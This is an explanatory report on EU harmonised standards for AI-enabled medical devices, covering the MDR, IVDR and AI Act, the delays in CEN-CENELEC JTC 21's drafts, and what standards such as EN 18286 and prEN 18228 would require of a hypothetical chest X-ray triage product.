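# Harmonised standards for AI medical devices: CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 and existing device standards

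## How European standards work in law, and the standards device makers already use

Manufacturers may sell a medical device in the EU only after showing that it meets the safety and performance requirements of EU law. These requirements are broad, and most manufacturers meet them by following technical standards. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. The Commission can then publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU, which is called *citation*. From then on, a product that follows the standard has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

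Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) covers medical devices, and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (the IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostic devices, meaning tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Devices that contain AI now also fall under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Makers of these devices already have established standards built around the MDR and IVDR, but they are still waiting for the AI Act's standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have assigned those to a joint technical committee, JTC 21, whose work is late.

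### When AI in a device is high-risk

JTC 21 is writing standards for requirements that apply only to *high-risk AI systems*. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI in products such as devices is high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the device also needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the MDR and IVDR, this assessment is done by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale.

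Software that marks suspected lung nodules on CT scans for a radiologist meets both conditions. It is a device in its own right, and the MDR places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, where a notified body must be involved. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this applies to the vast majority of AI devices, including those for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support. An app that predicts fertile days to help its user conceive can also be a medical device, but it falls in Class I, the lowest class, where most manufacturers certify their own products. If no notified body is involved, the app does not meet the second condition, and its AI is not high-risk, however sophisticated the model is.

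The safety-component condition matters for AI inside larger equipment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A model that stops an infusion pump from overdosing a patient qualifies. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation is excluded unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a model that predicts when an MRI scanner will need servicing is probably excluded.

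### From legal requirement to cited standard

EU product laws describe the result a product must achieve and leave most of the engineering to standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure or test method. *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), describes most fully how such a requirement is turned into a usable standard for devices. The MDCG consists of member state representatives and is chaired by the Commission, and its guidance is not binding. The AI Act relies on Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the same general law on standardisation that applies to devices.

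The Commission starts the process by issuing a standardisation request, a formal decision that sets out the standards it wants, the requirements for their content and the deadlines. It must first consult a committee of member states, and the request takes effect once the standards bodies accept it. The Commission issued the request for the MDR and IVDR, M/575, in April 2021 and amended it in 2023 and 2024. For the AI Act, it has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management.

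A technical committee then writes the draft. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. In the device sector they mostly work in parallel with the global bodies ISO and IEC, so a European standard such as EN ISO 14971 is largely the international text with a European foreword and annexes. A mature draft goes out to public enquiry under the prefix prEN. National standards bodies gather comments, the committee works through them, and the national bodies then vote formally. If the vote succeeds, CEN or CENELEC publishes the text as a European standard (EN). Outside experts called HAS consultants check the draft for the Commission at the first committee draft, at the enquiry and at the formal vote.

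An EN confers a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. CEN or CENELEC must first propose the standard for citation. The Commission then makes its own final assessment, and the consultants' reports are not binding on it. It can cite the standard, cite it with restrictions or refuse. This decision became more important in 2016, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Commission must oversee its development thoroughly. Since December 2018 the Commission has cited standards through implementing decisions instead of notices.

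The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) …/… amending Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (July 2026) shows how one standard went through these steps. CEN and CENELEC revised EN ISO 14155, the standard for clinical investigations of devices, in response to the 2021 request. The Commission assessed the new edition with them, found that it satisfied the MDR requirements it was meant to cover, and proposed to cite it. The old edition would stay on the list for another 18 months to give manufacturers time to adapt.

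CEN and CENELEC link a standard to a law by adding an annex, known as Annex Z. Its tables match the standard's clauses with the legal requirements and show which requirements the standard covers only in part or not at all. A standard that supports several laws needs a separate annex for each. The Commission cannot cite a standard without an adequate Annex Z, even if the technical content is good.

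### What the presumption gives a manufacturer

Article 40(1) of the AI Act applies this mechanism to AI. According to *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a high-risk system that conforms to cited standards, or parts of them, is presumed to meet the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The requirements concern risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

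According to the European Commission, when a manufacturer follows a cited standard, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Without such a standard, a manufacturer of software for finding tumours in mammograms must argue from the text of Article 10 that its training data are representative enough, and an assessor may dispute both its method and its result. If there is a cited standard, the manufacturer can show that it followed the relevant clauses, and an authority that still objects has to show that the system does not comply with the law.

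The presumption of conformity is much less than an approval. The notified body still examines the device, and under Article 43(3) the AI Act's requirements become part of that examination. Authorities can rebut the presumption with evidence. The manufacturer must still prove in the ordinary way that the device meets any requirement the annex leaves out, and cannot rely on a generous reading of the standard instead. On this point the MDCG cites the *Anstar* judgment of 2017, which held that a harmonised standard's scope cannot be wider than that of the request behind it.

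The first paragraph of Article 40 names only Section 2 of Chapter III, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. The Commission has still requested a standard for that system. The July 2026 amendment also added a paragraph to Article 40 on joint standards for the AI Act and product laws, and this paragraph refers to a presumption of conformity for Sections 2 and 3 together. It is unclear whether a standard for quality management alone can give a full presumption under the older wording.

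Standards are voluntary. According to the MDCG, neither authorities nor notified bodies may insist on a particular one, apart from narrow exceptions such as the symbols on device labels. The EU's General Court confirmed in the *Orona* case of 2023 that a manufacturer may choose its own equivalent solution, because requiring the standard would exclude alternatives however safe and effective they were. A manufacturer that does so needs to provide evidence, typically a gap analysis or a deeper risk assessment in the technical documentation. Notified bodies must also consider cited standards even when the manufacturer does not claim to follow them, so they are likely to question departures from those standards.

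### Four standards already in use

ISO 13485 sets requirements for a device company's quality management system, the documented procedures it uses to design products, control suppliers, handle complaints and correct faults. A certificate is evidence that the company works in an orderly way, but only indirect evidence of how well any one algorithm performs.

ISO 14971 describes how to manage the risks of a device. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause, and reduces the risks that exceed its criteria for acceptability. It then weighs the remaining risks against the device's benefits and revises the analysis as it receives reports from the device's use. The standard prescribes this procedure, but the manufacturer must set and justify the acceptable level of risk.

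IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical software: development from planning to release, maintenance, software risk management, configuration management and problem handling. How much of the standard applies depends on the software's safety class. Software is in Class A if it cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, Class B if it could lead to a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could lead to serious injury or death. When assigning the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, but may take into account protective measures outside the software. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, all classes need configuration management and problem resolution, but only Class C needs a documented detailed design.

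ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies a management system for any organisation that develops or uses AI, whether or not it works in medicine. The system includes policies, assigned responsibilities and assessments of AI risks and impacts. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions not aligned with the quality management system in the AI Act, so it has requested a separate standard.

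### Which of them the Commission has cited

The European Commission (2026) keeps a summary list of the standards with legal effect under the MDR. The version of 17 June 2026 includes the standards for quality management and risk management, each with a 2021 amendment that adds the European annexes. The *Summary of references of harmonised European standards* (2023) from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, includes the same two standards for the IVDR.

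| Standard | Cited under the MDR | Cited under the IVDR | Cited under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO 13485:2016 | Yes, January 2022 | Yes, 2022 | No |
| EN ISO 14971:2019 | Yes, May 2022 | Yes, 2022 | No |
| EN 62304:2006 | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | No | No | No |

The European Commission requested EN 62304, the European version of IEC 62304, under M/575, according to its *CEN-CENELEC Technical Committees / Bodies for healthcare standards, and their harmonised standards* (2024). But the standard is absent from the June 2026 list, and the draft decision of July 2026 would not add it. A second edition is in preparation. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical software, reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had drawn almost 1,500 comments and that publication might slip to 2029. CENELEC's working group was about to start on the annexes for the MDR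 and IVDR, to have them ready at the same time as the new edition. If publication does slip to 2029, a citation would come after August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to devices.

EN 62304 is one of many device standards not cited under the MDR. In January 2026, Casus Consulting (2026) counted 48 cited standards out of 277 requested, or 17%. MedTech Europe's *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026) puts the total at 65 by July, with 23 under the IVDR. Device makers therefore have years of experience with standards that carry no presumption of conformity.

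They can do so because the MDR requires software development to follow the "state of the art", including the principles of the development life cycle. EU law does not define the phrase, but the MDCG records the common view that the most recent editions of standards reflect it, whether or not the Commission has cited them. A manufacturer that follows EN 62304 can therefore give a notified body a credible account of how it controls its software. Its technical documentation must still show that the results satisfy the MDR itself. If the Commission had cited the standard under the MDR, the manufacturer could presume conformity with the requirements the standard covers. The state-of-the-art argument can also weaken as a standard ages. The Johner Institute still regards the 2015 version of IEC 62304 as state of the art, but reports growing doubts about the standard, which was first published in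 2006.

### Why citation under the MDR does not carry over to the AI Act

Even the two cited standards, EN ISO 13485 and EN ISO 14971, give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Each citation decision applies to only one law, and the presumption under the MDR covers only requirements "set out in that Regulation", in the words of the European Commission's July 2026 draft. In 2021, three years before the AI Act became law, CEN and CENELEC added annexes to both standards that map their clauses to the MDR and IVDR.

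When the IVDR was about to replace an older directive on diagnostics, the European Commission warned manufacturers in *Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/439* (2020) against using standards drafted for the directive to demonstrate conformity with the new regulation, because the requirements differed. Device law and the AI Act differ even more. Article 17(3) of the Act expressly allows a manufacturer to build its AI Act procedures into an existing ISO 13485 system, and the manufacturer can also reuse much of its risk file. But it will still have to show, with its own evidence, that the older procedures are enough to meet each AI Act requirement.

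## JTC 21's work from 2023 to 2026 and why it is late

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Five years later it had completed one of the main standards for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management, which the Commission cited in October 2026. Manufacturers are still waiting for the standards on risk management, training data and the other technical requirements.

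### The requests of 2023 and 2025

On 22 May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a first standardisation request, M/593 (decision C(2023)3215). The request covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The deadline was 30 April 2025.

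The early start gave the experts more time, but they had to work from a bill that could still change. In 2025, after the Act became law, the Commission issued a new request, M/613 (decision C(2025)3871), based on the final articles. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, although it formally repeals the 2023 decision. M/613 requires them to report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

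The standards bodies had missed their first deadline by mid-2025. They were then aiming for the end of the year, according to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union's AI Act*, but they missed that date too.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all their committees, met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. The new target for the standards was the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes to the usual procedure.

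First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish the six most delayed drafts. Working groups normally write their own texts, but under this arrangement they would receive the finished drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

Second, CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without a formal vote if it received a positive vote at the enquiry. This saves months, but the committee would not deal with the enquiry comments until the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The published standard could therefore contain faults that national bodies had already pointed out, and a device manufacturer that built its procedures around this first version might soon have to revise them.

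The small drafting group also reduces the influence of everyone outside it. CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They said they had consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, and that the enquiry would stay open to all. This defence is fair on access but less convincing on influence, because an expert who finds a technical mistake at the enquiry can no longer count on a correction before publication.

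### EN 18286, the first standard to be finished

The quality management standard, prEN 18286, was further along than the rest. According to its iTeh Standards catalogue entry, the draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, about seven weeks after the due date. The enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

CEN and CENELEC held a formal vote here instead of using the second shortcut, and the vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The text appears to have changed after the enquiry. The scope of the October draft included the "improvement" of a quality management system, but the catalogue's later description omits that word and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI.

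EN 18286 has been available since July 2026. Slides that the British standards body BSI (2026) presented on 21 July gave its status as "Not published; not yet cited in the OJEU" (the Official Journal), but BSI announced the publication three days later. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) confirmed it on 30 July, and the Estonian standards body EVS presented its national edition in August in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026).

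According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission then cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It was the first standard cited under the AI Act.

The wording of Article 40 leaves it unclear whether this citation gives a full presumption of conformity with Article 17. The recitals of the European Commission's 2025 request also mention the presumption only for Articles 9 to 15. While the standard was a draft, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that following it would "hopefully" confer a presumption once the Commission had cited it. Either way, a notified body will probably accept the standard as good evidence for Article 17.

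### Where the other standards stand

CEN-CENELEC announced EN 18286 at the end of July 2026 as the first published standard in support of the Act, so the others were still drafts then. There is no sign that the Commission had cited any of them by early December. The table lists the main ones.

| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 | Available since July 2026; citation on 14 October 2026 |
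| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN 18283 | Management of bias | 10 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12, 13 and 14 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
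| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | Draft in July 2026; no known citation |

JTC 21 is also writing a technical report, TR 18347, that explains how these standards fit together. It contains no requirements and will not lead to a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*.

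The only cited standard therefore concerns how a manufacturer is organised. None yet covers its training data or the accuracy of its algorithms.

### Causes of the delay

The most detailed account of what went wrong is in the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission has chosen to assess AI Act standards with its own staff rather than HAS consultants, so the officials used the checklist it had agreed with CEN-CENELEC for those consultants. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not merely repeat the law. A clause requiring manufacturers to use "appropriate" data would fail because Article 10 already requires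 that.

The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards related to one another. As an example of the last problem, when the quality management draft went to enquiry in October 2025, it referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights, but prEN 18228 was still a working draft. The committee is writing nine connected standards at once, so it has to revisit several of them whenever one changes.

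JTC 21 has also had to write more from scratch than device committees, which mostly adapt international texts. The Commission decided ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management, did not fit the Act. As early as June 2024, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act implementation risks* (2024) reported delays and disputes over how closely the European standards should follow ISO and IEC.

The subject is harder than most because the Commission asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry in September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed that such work involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Engineers can agree on how to measure an algorithm's error rate, but it is much harder for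 them to agree on how large a difference in error rates between groups of patients is acceptable. JTC 21 has to reach consensus on such questions with what CEN-CENELEC call the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to fix the problems in JTC 21. But the Commission seems to have caused some of the delay itself. It issued the first request before the law was final and replaced it only after the first deadline. The Commission said the February 2025 review helped to "clarify the expectations from the Commission", which was very late for experts due to deliver in April. In the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the legislators gave the delay as a reason for amending the Act.

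### The dispute over openness

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, three months before the boards adopted their shortcuts. It argued that large technology companies dominated the committee and that outsiders could not read meeting minutes or find out whom the experts worked for. Cited standards become part of EU law, so the group wanted the Commission to impose rules like those for its own expert groups, including requirements to publish affiliations and balance membership.

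On whether JTC 21's experts represent a balance of interests, the European Commission cited a survey that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The Commission also argued that industry must play a central part, because the work needs its expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

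These facts are evidence against the claim that large companies control everything, but they are not conclusive. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and a head count is a poor measure of influence when some employers can pay for far more meeting time than others. The Commission acknowledges that the cost of taking part is an obstacle for the organisations it funds. It has no official statistics of its own, and neither it nor the public can check the survey using the committee's online platform, which shows only which national body appointed each expert.

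The argument about minutes is mainly legal. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission replied that the ruling does not apply to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman noted, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's reading is plausible, but it makes the reasoning behind a standard hardest for the public to examine while there is still time to change the standard. Outsiders can comment at the public enquiry, but by then the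 committee has made most of its choices.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged it to use its powers to make the standards bodies more open, and added non-binding suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory won support for more transparency, but the Ombudsman made no finding that would cast doubt on EN 18286 or delay the remaining drafts.

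CEN-CENELEC responds that the committee already does more than most to inform outsiders, through newsletters, workshops and surveys. These help people follow the work, but they do not show who argued for a particular clause.

### How medical device experts take part

Experts from device companies, like anyone else, join JTC 21 by applying through a national standards body. Someone who cannot commit to regular meetings can still comment on a draft during its public enquiry. Small Business Standards also represents small manufacturers. Cost is a common obstacle, and the EU helps with it through StandICT.eu, which has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. Its next call will focus on AI and harmonised standards, according to the European Commission.

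The October 2025 measures make it harder for newcomers to influence the six delayed drafts, because the drafting group consists of people who were already active. JTC 21 does not disclose its experts' affiliations, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the experts know medical devices well.

This matters because the standards are meant to work for every sector, from recruitment software to radiology. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, uses ISO 13485, the quality management standard for devices, as an example of an existing system. Its introduction recommends building the new requirements into that system so a manufacturer does not need a second one. But the draft's comparison tables cover only ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, so device manufacturers have to work out the overlap with ISO 13485 themselves.

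## What the JTC 21 drafts add to the device standards

A hypothetical company sells one product, software that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). When the software detects a possible case, it flags the image and moves it to the top of the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist still reads every image. The MDR requires a notified body to assess the device, so its AI is high-risk under the AI Act. The company already follows ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304.

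Much of JTC 21's work will look familiar to this company because the committee borrowed heavily from the device standards. The drafts mostly add requirements for evidence that those standards do not explicitly require, such as how often the software misses disease in women compared with men, or a record of its output for a particular X-ray months earlier.

### Quality management

EN 18286 defines quality as the characteristics of an object that fulfil regulatory requirements. According to the October 2025 draft, which the Greek standards body ELOT has put online, this includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and privacy. Unlike ISO 9001, EN 18286 does not include customers' expectations in its definition. The pneumothorax software would therefore be of poor quality if its training data broke the AI Act's rules, even if radiologists liked its speed.

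Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) call this definition a "conceptual pivot" in *EN 18286*, their slides for BSI. The change is smaller for device companies than for most others, because ISO 13485 already focuses on regulatory requirements. Under the draft, an AI system's requirements must also be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflict, and ISO 13485 sets almost the same tests for design inputs. Device companies can keep most of their procedures for controlling documents, training staff and correcting faults.

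The draft extends the company's existing supplier checks to training data and to services such as annotation. The company would need criteria for choosing the hospitals that provide its X-rays and the radiologists who label them. The draft also allows a company to describe changes in advance, with test methods, acceptance limits and an assessment of the changes' combined effect. If the notified body has assessed a plan to retrain the model on images from new scanners, the retraining should not count as a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. The MDR's own rules on changes would still apply.

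The largest addition to ISO 13485 is probably the strategy for regulatory compliance. For each essential requirement of the AI Act, the company must choose among cited standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission may adopt itself), other standards and its own technical solutions. If it relies on other standards or its own solutions, it must justify them with objective evidence. The Commission has not yet cited any of the main standards for Articles 9 to 15, so the company would have to write this justification for each of those articles.

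EN 18286 also requires separate evidence for each AI system. A company can describe its quality system once for all its products, but each product needs its own requirements, test results, technical documentation and instructions. If the company launches a fracture detector, for example, it can keep its quality manual but must produce new evidence for the detector. If it then finds a fault in one product, it has to check whether its other products are affected.

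A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17. If the company obtains one because a hospital tender asks for it, the auditor will have assessed how the organisation governs AI, but not whether the pneumothorax software complies with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out controls if it justifies doing so, whereas a provider cannot opt out of the elements in Article 17. Naderi and colleagues find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches Article 17's requirements for a compliance strategy, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities.

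The same slides rate the overlap between the two standards as "high" for management responsibility, planning, support, documentation and review. The rating is BSI's own, without a published method, and BSI sells training and certification services in this field. The comparison table in the October 2025 draft supports the general pattern. It matches most management clauses with ISO/IEC 42001 but shows no counterpart for the compliance strategy or the chapter on operation and control. The pneumothorax company would gain little from ISO/IEC 42001 here, because ISO 13485 already gives it most of the same management procedures.

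EN 18286 does not cover all of Article 17 by itself. In the draft's Annex ZA, which maps its clauses to the AI Act, the entry for the risk management system applies only if that system complies with Article 9. A company therefore needs a compliant risk management system before it can rely fully on EN 18286.

### Risk management

The European draft on risk management, prEN 18228, closely follows ISO 14971 in its definition of risk and in its steps from hazard analysis to review after sale. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft, takes its definition of a risk management file from EN ISO 14971. Like ISO 14971, it lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

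ISO 14971 and prEN 18228 define harm differently. ISO 14971 covers injury or damage to health and damage to property or the environment. prEN 18228 covers damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. Its current definition, quoted in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts damage to property or the environment only if it can lead to one of those harms. A manufacturer that replaces its existing risk management file with one based on prEN 18228 could therefore omit risks that ISO 14971 covers. It should keep the existing entries and add risks to fundamental rights.

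Suppose the company tests its software on 1,000 patients with pneumothorax, half of them women. The software misses 30 men and 70 women. The overall miss rate is 10%, the limit the company set after accounting for the radiologist's reading. In a simple ISO 14971 analysis, the company might list a missed pneumothorax as the hazardous situation and delayed treatment as the harm, and judge the risk acceptable.

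But the software misses 14% of women and only 6% of men. Under prEN 18228, the company would also have to consider whether this gap interferes with the right to non-discrimination. The risk file would need a separate entry with an estimate of severity, a control measure such as retraining on more images of women, and a criterion for how large a gap is acceptable. A careful ISO 14971 analysis could find the same gap, because the additional women the software misses face physical harm, but the company would not have to assess unequal treatment as a harm in its own right.

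The usual severity scale, from minor injury to death, does not suit such entries. The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of severity from prEN 18228. Under that definition, severity depends on how many people's rights are at risk, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether children or others at particular risk are affected. Interference with a right counts even if the person is unaware of it, as a woman may be if her X-ray stays at the bottom of the worklist because the software missed her pneumothorax.

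prEN 18228 may also treat the weighing of risks against benefits differently. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer accept a remaining risk if the medical benefits outweigh it. The draft's table of contents lists no separate clause on this, although its clauses on acceptability criteria may allow it. The company would be unwise to assume that faster diagnosis for most patients justifies worse results for women.

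prEN 18228 also has a chapter on testing, including tests in real-world conditions, and requires the test plan to be in the risk file. The company can probably refer to its existing software and clinical tests there. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, the draft also gives explicit attention to the needs of vulnerable people. An annex to the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 recommends consulting affected people from the start, but this is optional. For the pneumothorax software, the company could ask patient groups which differences in performance they would consider unacceptable.

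### Training data and bias

Training images determine much of the pneumothorax software's behaviour, but IEC 62304 has no specific requirements for them, so the company could follow the standard carefully and still train its model on poor data.

Many X-rays of pneumothorax show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A model trained on these images may learn to recognise the tube and then miss untreated patients, who need help most. Code reviews and unit tests would not reveal the problem, because the code works as designed.

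Article 10 of the AI Act requires the company to examine where its images came from, how people labelled them, what gaps they have, and whether they contain biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. The draft on dataset quality and governance, prEN 18284, addresses these duties. It relies on prEN 18283, the draft on bias, for the requirements to detect and correct bias, so the company would need both. In practice, the company would have to test the software separately on images with and without drains, on images of men and of women, and on images from each type of scanner its customers use.

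### Logging

The other technical duties are now spread over more documents. JTC 21 originally planned prEN 18229 in two parts, and older lists still show that structure. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, now lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 on accuracy. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives August 2026 as the start date for Part 5 on robustness.

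IEC 62304 requires records of how software was developed, changed and corrected, but it does not require a log of each result the software produces in use. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically. CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

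For the pneumothorax software, this probably means recording the model version, a reference to the image, the score and whether the software raised a flag. An event can also be an expected change that does not happen, such as when an X-ray arrives but never gets a result. If harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A missed pneumothorax can be fatal, and a family may complain months later, so deleting logs after a few weeks would be hard to justify. The logs also contain health information, so the company has to balance the need to record and keep them with privacy.

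Part 1 also refers to prEN ISO/IEC 24970, a more general standard on AI logging, so the company will need that document too.

### Human oversight and transparency

A radiologist's reading of every image matters under both IEC 62304 and the AI Act. Under IEC 62304, the company may count the reading as a protective measure outside the software when it sets the software's safety class. But radiologists may look less carefully at images the software hasn't flagged (*automation bias*). If that happens often, the reading offers less protection than the company assumed.

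Article 14 requires the company to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. The draft of Part 3, whose contents appear in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on testing for automation bias. The company could show radiologists X-rays, including some the software has misread, and compare their results with and without its flags. The draft also covers how quickly people need to react, what happens when they are overloaded, and how they can disregard, override or reverse an output. For instance, a radiologist should be able to undo the software's changes to the worklist.

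Under a separate standard, IEC 62366-1, device companies already test how people use their products. The pneumothorax company can build on those tests, but it may not have measured whether radiologists follow wrong advice.

The MDR already requires instructions for use, so meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements mainly means adding to them. Article 13 of the AI Act requires information on the system's accuracy, limitations and oversight measures, and where appropriate its performance for specific groups. The manufacturer would have to tell hospitals about any remaining difference in performance between men and women.

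### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The company already measures how many cases its software finds and how many false alarms it raises, because the MDR requires clinical evidence. Article 15 of the AI Act also requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life. IEC 62304 does not specify how to measure a model's accuracy or how to detect a drop in accuracy when a hospital buys new scanners.

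Part 4 will cover accuracy in general, and another draft, prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision, including X-ray reading. Until these standards are ready, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers a non-binding guide on accuracy. A company could use the guide to prepare, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

CEN's *prEN 18282* covers cybersecurity, which under Article 15 includes attacks on the model as well as on ordinary software. An attacker could corrupt the training images or make small changes to an X-ray that cause the model to miss a pneumothorax. Many device companies already use IEC 81001-5-1 for secure software development, so they have a process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but they would need to add tests for these AI-specific attacks.

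### ISO and IEC work on machine learning in devices

The device sector is doing some of this work too. In 2023, BSI and its American counterpart AAMI published BS/AAMI 34971, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO has been preparing similar guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2. IEC has projects on testing AI-enabled devices (IEC 63450) and evaluating their performance (IEC 63521). These documents are more specific to medical products than JTC 21's drafts.

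The international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has published 44 standards and has 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité. They include series on data quality and the robustness of neural networks. The pneumothorax company can use these documents as "other standards" in its compliance strategy, but following them gives no presumption of conformity.

### Combining the procedures

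A manufacturer can use one quality system and one technical file for both the AI Act and device law. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets manufacturers integrate the required testing, reporting and documentation into what they already have under device law, and Article 17(3) lets them do the same for quality management. Article 9(10) allows a combined risk management process. Adam Leon Smith notes that the Commission's request for EN 18286 also asked for consistency with standards under existing product laws.

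The main guidance for devices is MDCG 2025-6, which the MDCG and the AI Board, a group of member state representatives, published in June 2025. It explains that the MDR and the AI Act apply together and encourages manufacturers to integrate their procedures and documentation. It predates both the July 2026 amendment and the published EN 18286, so it cannot settle how the new clauses fit with ISO 13485.

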